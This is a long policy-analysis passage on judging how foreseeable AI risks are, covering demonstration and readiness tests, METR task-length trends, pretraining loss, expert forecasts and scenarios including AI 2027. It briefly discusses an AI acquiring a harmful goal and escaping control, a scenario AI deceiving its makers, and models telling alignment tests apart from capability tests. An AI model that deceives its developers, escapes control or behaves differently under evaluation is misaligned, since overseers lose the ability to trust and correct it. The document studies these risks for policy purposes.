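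In a later commentary, *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) addressed the related argument that it is better to raise an irrelevant concern than to be unprepared. They replied that this ignores the attention irrelevant concerns take away from relevant ones. Ethicists were giving a lot of attention to implants that might one day read thoughts, but had mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation, which already helped patients with Parkinson's disease and could also alter their moods and even personalities. Nordmann and Rip accepted speculation as a normal part of ethics but wanted "reality checks" on the promises behind it, and observed that few institutions had any incentive to provide them.

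Both sides want effort to go where it does the most good, but they disagree about whether anyone can estimate the odds. Suppose a future system might cause a disaster that kills 10 million people. The expected loss is 10,000 lives if the chance is one in 1,000, but only one life if the chance is one in 10 million. Someone who cannot tell which chance is closer to the truth cannot use Roache's criterion to compare the disaster with a certain harm that kills 500. Nordmann's approach would put the certain harm first, which is a bad mistake if the chance of disaster is one in 1,000.

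Nordmann's criticism of Bostrom is also less convincing now. In 2006 Bostrom wrote that leaving human-level AI out of a scenario for 2050 was a big assumption, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann saw this as inferring equal odds from uncertainty and compared it to the way creationists shift the burden of proof. Bostrom's conclusion was more modest, and few people would now refuse even to consider human-level AI by 2050. But Nordmann is right about the form of the argument. "Nobody can rule it out" applies to almost anything, so it doesn't help a legislator decide which possibilities to prepare for.

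Grunwald argues that speculation has a place in thinking about future technologies, provided that people clarify what kind of knowledge it relies on, but that it does not count as applied ethics. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* argues that speculation about computing can bring up values and questions that people would otherwise miss. These are good reasons to let researchers speculate, but legislators need stronger grounds before they impose duties on anyone. They could use at least four tests.

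### Has anyone demonstrated it?

The simplest test of whether a future system is foreseeable is whether a research demonstration exists. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) partly used this test to choose which technologies to cover. It describes, for example, a fully automated system that wrote tweets tailored to a user's interests and persuaded many recipients to click on a link. That demonstration made automated phishing, in which a fraudster tricks people with personalised messages, foreseeable rather than speculative.

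A demonstration shows that something has worked at least once, often in favourable conditions. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held a contest in which programs attacked one another's systems while defending their own. The winning program then did poorly against human experts. An observer could have taken these results as evidence either that automated hacking was close or that it was far off.

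This test also misses abilities that nobody has shown in public. A company may keep its results private, and fundamental research may have nothing to show yet. Brey (2012) points out that researchers at that stage may know nothing about the devices their work will lead to, so reflection on the consequences "may be wholly speculative". A strict demonstration test therefore works best for the next few years and tends to exclude everything later, which again ties speculation to distance in time.

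### How mature is the technology?

Engineers rate a technology's maturity on a scale of technology readiness levels, from 1, where scientists have observed only the basic principles, to 9, where the finished system has been shown to work in actual use. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) used levels 5 to 7 to choose realistic cases for a study of who pays when AI causes harm. These levels include experimental systems that engineers have tested in restricted settings or piloted in real ones. The resulting cases were cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education, all close enough to reality for lawyers and engineers to work out what a victim would have to prove.

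de Jong proposes matching the kind of ethical question to the readiness level. While a technology is immature, ethicists would examine the visions people have for it, who promotes those visions and who would live with the results. They would turn to specific consequences as it matures. De Jong adds that even unlikely scenarios may deserve serious attention if the impact could be vast, which concedes a good deal to Roache.

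Readiness levels suit a drone better than a general-purpose AI model because a drone has a main function, and engineers can rate how well it performs. An AI model might be at level 9 as a writing assistant but at level 4 as a laboratory assistant. Developers also do not build each ability separately, so one training run can raise a model by several levels in a field that nobody was tracking. A regulator who uses the scale for AI should rate every major model on each dangerous use.

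### Would more of the same be enough?

A system that no one has demonstrated can also be foreseeable if developers could build it with more of the inputs they already use. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used the term "prosaic" AI for advanced AI that people build with methods like the existing ones, without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He did not claim that this would definitely happen, but if it was possible, researchers could start on the safety problems immediately because the relevant methods already existed.

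Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks, states similar assumptions explicitly. It assumes that developers will continue with the current approach, that AI will not stop improving at the human level, and that nobody knows how soon very capable systems will arrive. It also assumes that AI could speed up its own development, and that capabilities will grow without large jumps relative to inputs such as computing power and research effort. Readers who reject the paper's conclusions can use this list to identify which assumption they dispute.

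Progress can surprise legislators even if capability rises smoothly with research effort. If AI suddenly multiplies that effort, they could see several years' worth of progress in a few months. A system can therefore be foreseeable from its inputs even when its arrival date is very uncertain.

The test's weakness is that nobody can be sure more inputs would be enough until someone has paid to try them. Researchers can use scaling laws to forecast fairly easily how well a larger model will predict text, but forecasting which abilities will come with the improvement is much harder. People who apply the test can also read too much into it. The possibility that more computing power would be enough gives a claim a plausible mechanism, but the claim may still be improbable.

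### Unlikely catastrophes and "pure conjecture"

The tests so far barely cover how bad a harm could be. An American environmental rule addressed this directly. The Council on Environmental Quality (1986), a White House body, required federal agencies that lacked information about a project's significant effects to admit the gap, explain why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the effects with generally accepted methods. The council dropped an earlier requirement to analyse the worst case.

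The rule still counted catastrophic effects with a low probability as "reasonably foreseeable", provided that the analysis had credible scientific support, was "not based on pure conjecture" and was "within the rule of reason". The last condition means roughly that the analysis had to be useful and proportionate. FindLaw's *Incomplete or unavailable information* gives this wording as of January 2025, by which time the provision had a new number.

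Under this standard, certainty about a risk doesn't depend on how likely the risk is or how soon it might occur. A one-in-a-million dam accident could qualify if engineers understood how the dam might fail. A disaster with no known cause could not, even if someone claimed it was likely. A claim that an AI model could help a novice make a known pathogen would have a good chance of qualifying, because evaluators can test the model and biologists can judge its advice. A claim that some future model will control people's minds by an unknown method would be pure conjecture.

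The standard is no longer in force as a common federal rule. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) removed it, along with the rest of the council's regulations, effective April 11, 2025. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the council finalized the removal without changes in January 2026, having concluded that it had no authority to bind other agencies. Each agency now follows its own procedures. A drafter can still borrow the 1986 wording but should not cite it as current law.

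The phrase "credible scientific evidence" would also need clarifying, because experts disagree about many AI risks and the phrase does not specify how many experts an agency must convince. Much of the best evidence belongs to the companies the law would regulate. An AI statute would have to name who decides what is credible and give that body access to unpublished test results.

Liability law instead uses foreseeability to judge past conduct. After an accident, a court asks whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen and prevented it. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe a defence that protects producers if scientific knowledge at the time of release could not have revealed a product's defect. This defence could benefit a developer for having built something unpredictable. A European expert group suggested that it should not apply to systems that keep learning after release,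 whose later behaviour is especially hard to predict.

### Four claims, then and now

The 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues is a good baseline because it recorded the evidence for several claims when most people considered them futuristic.

In early 2018, convincing synthetic video was foreseeable by every test above except a demand for finished products. Programs could already generate still images of faces that were nearly indistinguishable from photographs, although such images had been crude only a few years earlier, and companies were starting to sell software that imitated individual voices. These abilities were closely related to synthetic video, the trend was rapid, and no new discovery was needed. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published that February, predicted that tools for authenticating recordings would lose their edge over forgery and suggested that chatbots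 might eventually pose as another person in a video chat. Convincing synthetic video has since been observed. In February 2024, Hong Kong police described a fraud in which an employee transferred about $25 million after a video call where the other participants were fakes.

The evidence was weaker for AI that finds unknown software flaws. Security researchers already had automated tools that tried huge numbers of inputs to make a program fail, and some products used machine learning to predict which code might be vulnerable. But the DARPA winner had lost to human experts. According to the 2018 paper, AI hacking tools might take some time to outperform people, and there was no known publicly documented attack that used AI. The claim was plausible, but a careful analyst could have doubted that it was likely to come true within five years.

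This too has now been observed. In November 2024 Google reported that an AI agent called Big Sleep had found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, whose developers fixed it before it reached an official release. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI have found in cryptography go further, because they are in the underlying mathematics. An AI that can find a flaw can't necessarily exploit it, as Kimi K3's failures with known browser flaws illustrate.

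AI that automates AI research should be classified in stages. By 2018 researchers had programs that searched for better neural network designs, which is a narrow part of AI research. Brundage and colleagues mentioned AI "greatly expediting scientific research" only as a promise for the more distant future. Since METR's study of Anthropic, AI that speeds up AI research counts as observed, at least at one company. AI that does nearly all of the research under human direction is a foreseeable extension. It needs more of the abilities that models already show, although choosing which questions to study may be harder to automate than writing code.

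The strongest version of the claim is that AI will improve itself faster and faster without people. The mechanism is clear, as better models do better research, which produces better models. Whether the process accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find and how much limited computing power delays experiments. A speed-up at one company provides little evidence about either, so this version is plausible but unresolved.

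Superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task, is the hardest case. The 2018 report cited a survey in which nearly all AI researchers expected AI to eventually exceed human performance at every task they were asked about, and most thought this more likely than not within fifty years. The survey was evidence of expert opinion but showed little about how this would happen. The report called the consequences "difficult to conceptualize" and left them outside its main scope.

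In 2018 the standard examples of superhuman AI were games such as chess and Go. AI has since produced superhuman results in more fields, including settling the invariant subspace problem, but no system yet outperforms people in every field. A prediction of superintelligence is plausible if it is based on existing training methods, the lack of a ceiling at the human level and AI's growing role in research, but it is still speculative if it only asserts that superintelligence is inevitable.

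Claims about what a superintelligence would do are usually much weaker. Suppose an argument for a particular disaster has four steps: developers build the system, it acquires a harmful goal, it escapes control, and nobody can stop it. If each step has a 70% chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of all four is about 24%. People using Nordmann's "if and then" often overlook this multiplication because they discuss the last step as if the others had already happened. Still, a 24% chance of catastrophe would be alarming, so an improbable outcome may justify action.

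| Claim | Support in early 2018 | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing synthetic video | Realistic still images and imitated voices, with a rapid trend | Observed |
| AI that finds unknown software flaws | Automated tools and a program that lost to human experts | Observed |
| AI that automates AI research | Narrow tools for designing networks | Speed-up observed; near-full automation foreseeable; runaway improvement plausible |
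| Superintelligence | Expert opinion and superhuman play in games | Not observed; plausible if the claim comes with a mechanism |

These four claims are not a fair sample of predictions about AI, because people remember forecasts that came true. A list from 2018 that included driverless taxis in every city by 2021 would look worse. Still, the cases show that analysts in 2018 could have told the claims apart by the evidence for them, without knowing when any would come true.

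### Wording an analyst can use

"AI may soon automate AI research" is hard to use in policy, because almost nothing could prove it wrong. A usable version gives the mechanism, the assumptions, the confidence and what would refute the claim:

> By the end of 2028, AI systems could do most of the work of improving models at a leading AI company, because they already speed up that work and can complete increasingly long tasks. This assumes that companies keep adding computing power and that skill at well-specified tasks carries over to choosing what to study. We are moderately confident, at about 60%. We would withdraw the claim if, by the end of 2027, evaluators found no similar speed-up at other companies or that models had stopped improving at open-ended research.

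The 60% figure is only an illustration. An analyst with no basis for a number should write "plausible" and describe the mechanism, keeping "probable" for claims with evidence about the odds. "Possible" is best reserved for systems that nothing known rules out. If a claim has no mechanism yet, the analyst can still include it as a research question, labelled as speculative.

Analysts should make clear throughout a report which claims depend on assumptions. An analyst who writes on page 3 that AI could automate research if progress continues should not refer on page 40 to "the coming automation of research". When a conclusion depends on several steps, the analyst should state their confidence in the whole chain as well as in each step.

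A refutation condition must be observable before it is too late to matter. "We would change our minds if superintelligence never arrived" fails this test. A better condition would be several years in which companies greatly increased training compute but models hardly improved at work that people find hard to specify. In 2018, an analyst could have promised to withdraw the claim about synthetic video if authentication tools still reliably caught the best forgeries in 2023.

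It also helps to judge the mechanism and the date separately. The Hong Kong fraud came to light about six years after the 2018 report, which covered only the next five years. An analyst who predicted such a fraud by 2023 would have been right about the technology but wrong about the date. A legislator who dropped the subject when that deadline passed would have done so a year before the fraud.

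## Projecting the next systems from trends, forecasts and scenarios

A policy report that describes how a future system could come about also needs a rough estimate of when to expect it and how capable it will be. Analysts usually extend a measured trend, ask experts for probabilities, or write scenarios. People have used all three methods on AI for long enough to compare the results with what happened.

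### How METR measures task length

The best-known trend in AI capability is METR's measure of task length. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it with three sets of software and research tasks, which take people anywhere from one second to 16 hours. METR proceeds in four steps:

1. People with relevant expertise attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
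2. An AI agent attempts each task, about eight times according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The agent's task length at 50% success is the human time at which this curve passes through 50%.

The curve can be written as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the task length at 50% success, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's first figures for GPT-5 as task lengths of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points give a b of about 0.8, and on that curve GPT-5 would complete an eight-hour task about 26% of the time. For 99% success, the task would have to be about half a minute long, although such an extreme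 figure depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

An agent with a task length of two hours may need only minutes for a task that takes a person two hours, and it fails at half of such tasks. The task length therefore does not mean that the agent works for two hours, or that it can do everything a person does in that time.

### The projection worked forward

The February 2026 *International AI Safety Report* gave a task length of 30 minutes at 80% success and a doubling time of seven months. The projected length after m months is therefore 30 × 2^(m/7) minutes, which is about 1.6 hours after one year and 5.4 hours after two.

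The seven-month figure comes from Kwa and colleagues, who calculated it for models since 2019 but noted that the pace might have increased in 2024. By November 2026, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) was giving the doubling time as four months. A forum discussion titled *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts it slightly lower still, since tenfold growth a year means doubling about every 3.6 months. The choice makes an enormous difference within a few years:

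| Doubling time | After one year | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven months | 1.6 hours | 5.4 hours | 58 hours |
| Four months | 4 hours | 32 hours | 2,048 hours |

The bottom right figure is roughly a working year. One analyst could therefore tell a minister to expect agents in 2030 that handle a week's work, while another who starts from the same 30 minutes could say a year's work.

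The results so far favour the faster trend, though less clearly than headlines suggested. On METR's revised task set, GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a task length of about three hours at 50% success, as Lee reports. A seven-month doubling time would have put the best model at about five and a half hours six months later, and a four-month doubling time at about eight and a half. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was 12 hours, but the interval around that estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, so it could not rule out either trend.

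These are also figures for 50% success, while the projection is for 80%. The two used to grow at the same rate, but *METR time horizons now 10x year* includes the observation that they had begun to diverge. A jump in the 50% figure may therefore not bring an equal jump at 80%, which matters to an official who wants to know when agents will be reliable.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January revision, still contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgment. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A single number for task length can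 no longer describe both the capabilities that are growing exponentially and the work that requires judgment.

The pace of METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than any single measurement of how long a task AI can complete. METR treats each task's human completion time as exact, even though it may rest on a few attempts or, where nobody succeeded, on a guess. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added this uncertainty to the analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons themselves were much less stable, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too high or too low. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

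Misjudging task length by a factor of 2.3 has a limited effect on a forecast of dates. It shifts the date on which agents reach a given task length by about eight months if the doubling time is seven months, and by about five months if it is four. A wrong doubling time is more serious because the resulting error grows the further ahead the forecast extends.

### What breaks a trend

An exponential trend continues only while its inputs keep growing. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, it would be 625 times today's level in four years. Even if chips delivered 1.65 times as much compute per dollar each year, the largest run would cost about 84 times as much as it does today. Investors might refuse to pay that, or utilities might fail to supply the power, and a chart of past task lengths contains no information about either.

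However, a limit on the size of training runs might slow progress less than expected. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on figures from Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. If those totals include post-training, most of the year's Claude models are below the compute threshold in California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act.

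A trend can also continue on a test while becoming a weaker guide to performance outside it. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's measure gives policymakers almost no information about real work, partly because of differences between the test tasks and real work that METR itself lists. Every task must be one that a program can score, no task involves other autonomous agents, few involve scarce resources, and few penalize mistakes. METR's *Notes* describe a related problem with SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repair. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed.

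The trend's growth rate can still be right even if its level is too high, as it would be if half of all passing work were unusable every year. The growth rate misleads only if the gap between tests and real work widens, as Naam argues it has. There is some independent evidence for uneven growth. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found no acceleration on an index built from WeirdML, although other measures sped up when reasoning models appeared. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests the index did not speed up because developers had not focused their recent training on such restricted conditions. Witkin's conclusion is too strong, since a test can predict something about work without matching it, but task lengths do not translate directly into jobs.

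AI's contribution to AI research could make capabilities improve faster than past trends suggest. METR's study of Anthropic found that capabilities had been improving almost twice as fast since October 2025. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that about 80% of this speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own models. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself.) Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public version, so outsiders have to take METR's judgment largely on trust.

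A less dramatic explanation may be that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year after OpenAI did. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models sped up by a similar factor when the company introduced this training in 2024, and that nobody credited AI agents for it. Anthropic's models showed no such jump at the time.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If better training methods gave Anthropic a one-time boost, its progress should continue at the new speed. If its models are doing the research, each better model should raise the speed again. Data from a few more releases would help distinguish the two, so an agency has good reason to collect it from several companies. METR's confidential evidence may already favour the second explanation, but an official who can't see it should plan for both.

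### Pre-training loss in 2026

OpenAI's November 2026 record of how well its models predict unseen text is a different kind of trend, because it does not depend on any set of tasks. Developers measure how badly a model predicts the next token with a quantity called loss, or log-perplexity:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

N is the number of tokens in a text that the model has not seen, and p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 37% for the correct token. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to 47%.

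In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR. They fitted two straight lines, meeting at a breakpoint, to the losses of 13 models, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Small changes in loss have accompanied large changes in what models can do. GPT-4, with a loss of about 0.91, could reason usefully in steps. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76 and began to get groundbreaking results. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68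 but does not know what they will be.

This is the clearest example of a smooth trend hiding a sudden capability. An analyst could have correctly extended the loss curve to 0.76 without predicting the sudden gain in mathematical ability.

The date is uncertain too. At the 2026 rate, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months and to 0.68 in about six. At the earlier rate, it would take nearly three years to reach 0.70 and more than three and a half to reach 0.68.

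OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though AI has contributed to the design of its most recent models. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that catching up should be the default explanation, because OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years and then combined two years of research in a model released around March 2026. If so, the recent rapid progress partly makes up for the earlier plateau, and it would be a mistake to project the same pace several years ahead.

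The result may partly reflect how it was measured. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison. He also notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its sample of unseen text is small.

Loss is also an incomplete guide to capability because it ignores what happens after pre-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI and discussed this drawback. The comparison below, from IT之家's account, uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

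| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 22 points apart. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree not to cross certain limits, based on loss and other measures, until they can monitor their models better. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

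In 2026 the mismatch reversed, and loss fell much faster while the general capability indices stayed on trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the mismatch arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

A policy document can rely on trends to set review dates and plan an agency's budget for a year or two. With a four-month doubling time, for example, task length would grow 64-fold in the two years between reviews under the FRONTIER Act, which is a strong argument for more frequent reviews. Trends cannot support a claim that a particular dangerous ability will appear in a particular year. A document that uses a trend should give results for at least two growth rates and name the tasks used to measure it.

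### Asking experts

Experts can account for factors that charts leave out, such as a shortage of electricity or a new training method. The Forecasting Research Institute has organised two large efforts to collect their views. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, 169 people made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the second effort, a three-year series of surveys that began in June 2025.

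Both include specialists and "superforecasters", people with no particular knowledge of AI but an excellent record of predicting world events. Most superforecasters qualified through an earlier forecasting tournament, and others through accurate forecasts on a public website. The panel's specialists include AI scientists, policy researchers and people from industry. In the first three waves of surveys, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes per survey and wrote over 460,000 words explaining their answers.

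One question was about FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that leading models solved about 25% of them in the autumn of 2025, up from about 10% at the start of that year. Only 23% of the experts expected models to saturate the test by the end of 2030. According to Aigazine, the panel also gave a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven problems.

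AI reached the second milestone within about a year. gw, discussing OpenAI's loss data, refers to the company's model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The FrontierMath question has four years left, but the 77% who doubted that models would saturate the benchmark now look too cautious.

One surprise does not show that a forecast was bad, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. But forecasters have underestimated AI in other cases. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI research have also been too low. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI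 safety researcher, as expecting AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, whereas METR's estimate for Anthropic was about 1.9.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Those questions covered climate, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, so the result does not show which group forecasts AI better. A drafter who quotes one group should therefore quote the other too.

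Forecasts about adoption need to be considered separately from forecasts about capability. The panel's median forecast was that generative AI would assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in November 2024. Experts who underestimated what AI can do in mathematics might still be right about adoption, because employers have to change how they work before an ability leads to more measured use.

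Misreporting what a forecasting question asked can do as much harm as a bad forecast. The panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid one, AI outperforms any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The experts were asked what percentage of panellists would choose each description at the end of 2030, and their answers averaged 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. The institute first presented these figures as the chances of each outcome. But an expert who was almost certain that progress would be moderate could still expect 23% of panellists to call it rapid.

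The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after readers pointed this out, as the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* shows. One critic also objected that even the slow scenario came close to human-level AI, so people who expected much less had no suitable option. A fourth wave then asked directly about AI's effect on AI research and development. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains that the aim was to get forecasts about the mechanism by which AI could cause an explosion of capabilities. Such questions are more useful to legislators than a choice between three scenarios, because the answer to each can be checked separately.

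Expert forecasts can show a legislator that informed people take a possibility seriously, and roughly how much they disagree. They can also justify preparing for it. A 20% chance within five years was already a good reason for a research agency to think about what automated mathematics would mean for cryptography. But expert forecasts are a poor basis for ruling anything out, given their record on AI. A policy document should print the exact question and the spread of answers along with the median, because an agency that plans only for the median will be unprepared for outcomes that a large minority expected.

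### The OECD and UK scenarios

Scenarios let officials plan without first agreeing on how likely each future is. Each scenario describes a different possible future, and officials check how a policy would perform in it. The scenarios do not have to be equally likely, but they should cover the outcomes that would require different decisions.

In February 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published four scenarios for AI in 2030, based on research evidence and expert opinion. Progress stalls in one, slows in another, continues at its recent pace in a third and accelerates in the last. The results range from systems much like those of 2025 to systems that match or exceed people across most mental tasks. The OECD's capability indicators, which rate AI on five levels in areas such as language, problem solving and social interaction, give the scenarios a common scale.

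The UK Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, started from more than the speed of progress. For the Bletchley summit in 2023, it worked with experts to choose five uncertainties: how capable AI would be, who would own and control it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how countries would cooperate or compete. Even with only two possible answers to each, there would be 32 combinations. The office wrote up five, set in 2030:

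| UK scenario, 2023 | What AI is like | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Highly capable open-source models that behave unpredictably | Accidents and misuse |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Capable but narrow systems, controlled by technology companies | Lost jobs and a public backlash |
| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems with many different owners | More malicious use than the authorities can handle |
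| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Very general systems that spread quickly through the economy | Nobody can test a system for everything it might do |
| AI Disappoints | Slow improvement | Few benefits and disappointed investors |

The office published five new scenarios in June 2026. The 2023 set is more useful for judging the method, because it can be compared with three years of events. So far, the capability forecast in AI Disappoints looks clearly wrong, while parts of several other scenarios have come true at the same time. The best open-weight models are about four months behind the closed ones, which brings the world closer to the first scenario than a reader in 2023 might have expected. Evaluators also face some of the problems described in Advanced AI on a Knife Edge. In a November 2026 study summarised in METR's *Notes*, researchers compared 19 tests of alignment (whether a model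 behaves as intended) with 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a test environment looked fake.

A set of scenarios is hard to prove wrong because something in it will usually resemble what happens. It can still fail if events fall outside all the scenarios or if officials plan for only one.

The OECD's scenarios are easier to monitor because an official can compare the latest task lengths with each speed of progress. But they don't distinguish a fast future controlled by three companies from one in which anyone can download the best model. The UK scenarios do, which matters because those two futures need different laws. However, the UK scenarios vary several things at once, so if a policy fails in one, officials have to work out which feature caused the failure.

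Both sets of scenarios can be used to test the FRONTIER Act without estimating how likely each scenario is. In the OECD's slower scenarios, the Act's threshold of 10^26 operations would probably last for years. If better algorithms speed up progress, dangerous models could fall below the threshold, which officials may raise but not lower. In the UK's first scenario, duties on developers do little to restrain people who have already downloaded a model. In the second, narrow systems cause the disruption, and a law on general-purpose models might not cover them.

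In a policy document, scenarios can support a claim that a rule works in some futures and fails in others. They cannot show that a future is likely, and an official should not assign each of four scenarios a 25% probability. They also do not justify spending a fixed sum on a problem unless someone estimates how probable the problem is.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, describes one scenario in detail. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. They drew on trend extrapolations, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

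The story follows a fictional company called OpenBrain almost month by month. In early 2026 its AI speeds up algorithmic progress by 50%. China steals the weights of a later model. By March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that writes code better than any person, and its research speeds up until it reaches superintelligence around the end of that year. The story then has two endings, one in which OpenBrain races on and AI eventually kills nearly everyone, and another in which OpenBrain slows down and keeps control.

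Readers often took the title of *AI 2027* as its central forecast. Its authors considered 2027 a leading candidate for the year, but several expected these events later, and Kokotajlo's median was 2028. In late 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median to around 2030, and that December the group published a new model that put full automation of coding a few years later than the original. A METR researcher then built a simpler version with eight parameters, which predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. More recently, forecasts have moved earlier again. Mowshowitz describes METR's finding at Anthropic as "several months ahead" of the *AI 2027* timeline and thinks a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away.

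How accurate *AI 2027* has been so far depends on the measure. In August 2025, Aaron Staley pointed out in the discussion on tdo's page that the scenario required a score of 85% on a software test by the end of that month, but the best model had about 75%. Another participant read the fastest *AI 2027* curve as projecting a task length of four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025, but GPT-5 had managed only 25 minutes. Growth in Naam's data on real work at OpenAI has also been much slower than the scenario projected. The scenario looks much better, or even too cautious, on the speed of AI research, although its figure is for algorithmic progress and METR's is for capability in general.

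### Why a detailed story seems more likely than it is

A story can never be more probable than any one of its parts. If A is the arrival of an AI that can automate research by the end of 2027 and B is the theft of its predecessor by China, then

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

because every future that contains both events also contains A. The loss adds up quickly. A story with 20 details, each 90% likely given the ones before it, has only a 12% chance of being right throughout.

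People tend to judge a more detailed scenario as more probable, even though it requires more to happen. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how probable a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was. They asked others about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break, and this group gave the higher probability. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine. *AI 2027* gives a reason for almost everything in it, which may have the same effect on its readers.

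AI 2027 acknowledges that it cannot get every detail right and compares the task to predicting the course of a third world war. It argues that writing down a whole sequence of events exposes problems that a general statement hides. Someone writing a scenario in which AI automates research has to decide what the government does when it finds out, whether rivals can steal the model and who notices if it deceives its makers. AI 2027 compares this exercise to armed forces rehearsing a conflict over Taiwan. It also invited people who disagreed to write equally specific alternatives and offered prizes for them.

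This is a good defence of writing the story. The detail also let critics check it, since they could not have found a ten-point error in a test score if the story had only predicted rapid progress. But the defence does not address the worry about how legislators will read the story. One gripping account can lead them to overlook futures that are just as likely, and publishing two endings helps only a little because they share everything up to the split.

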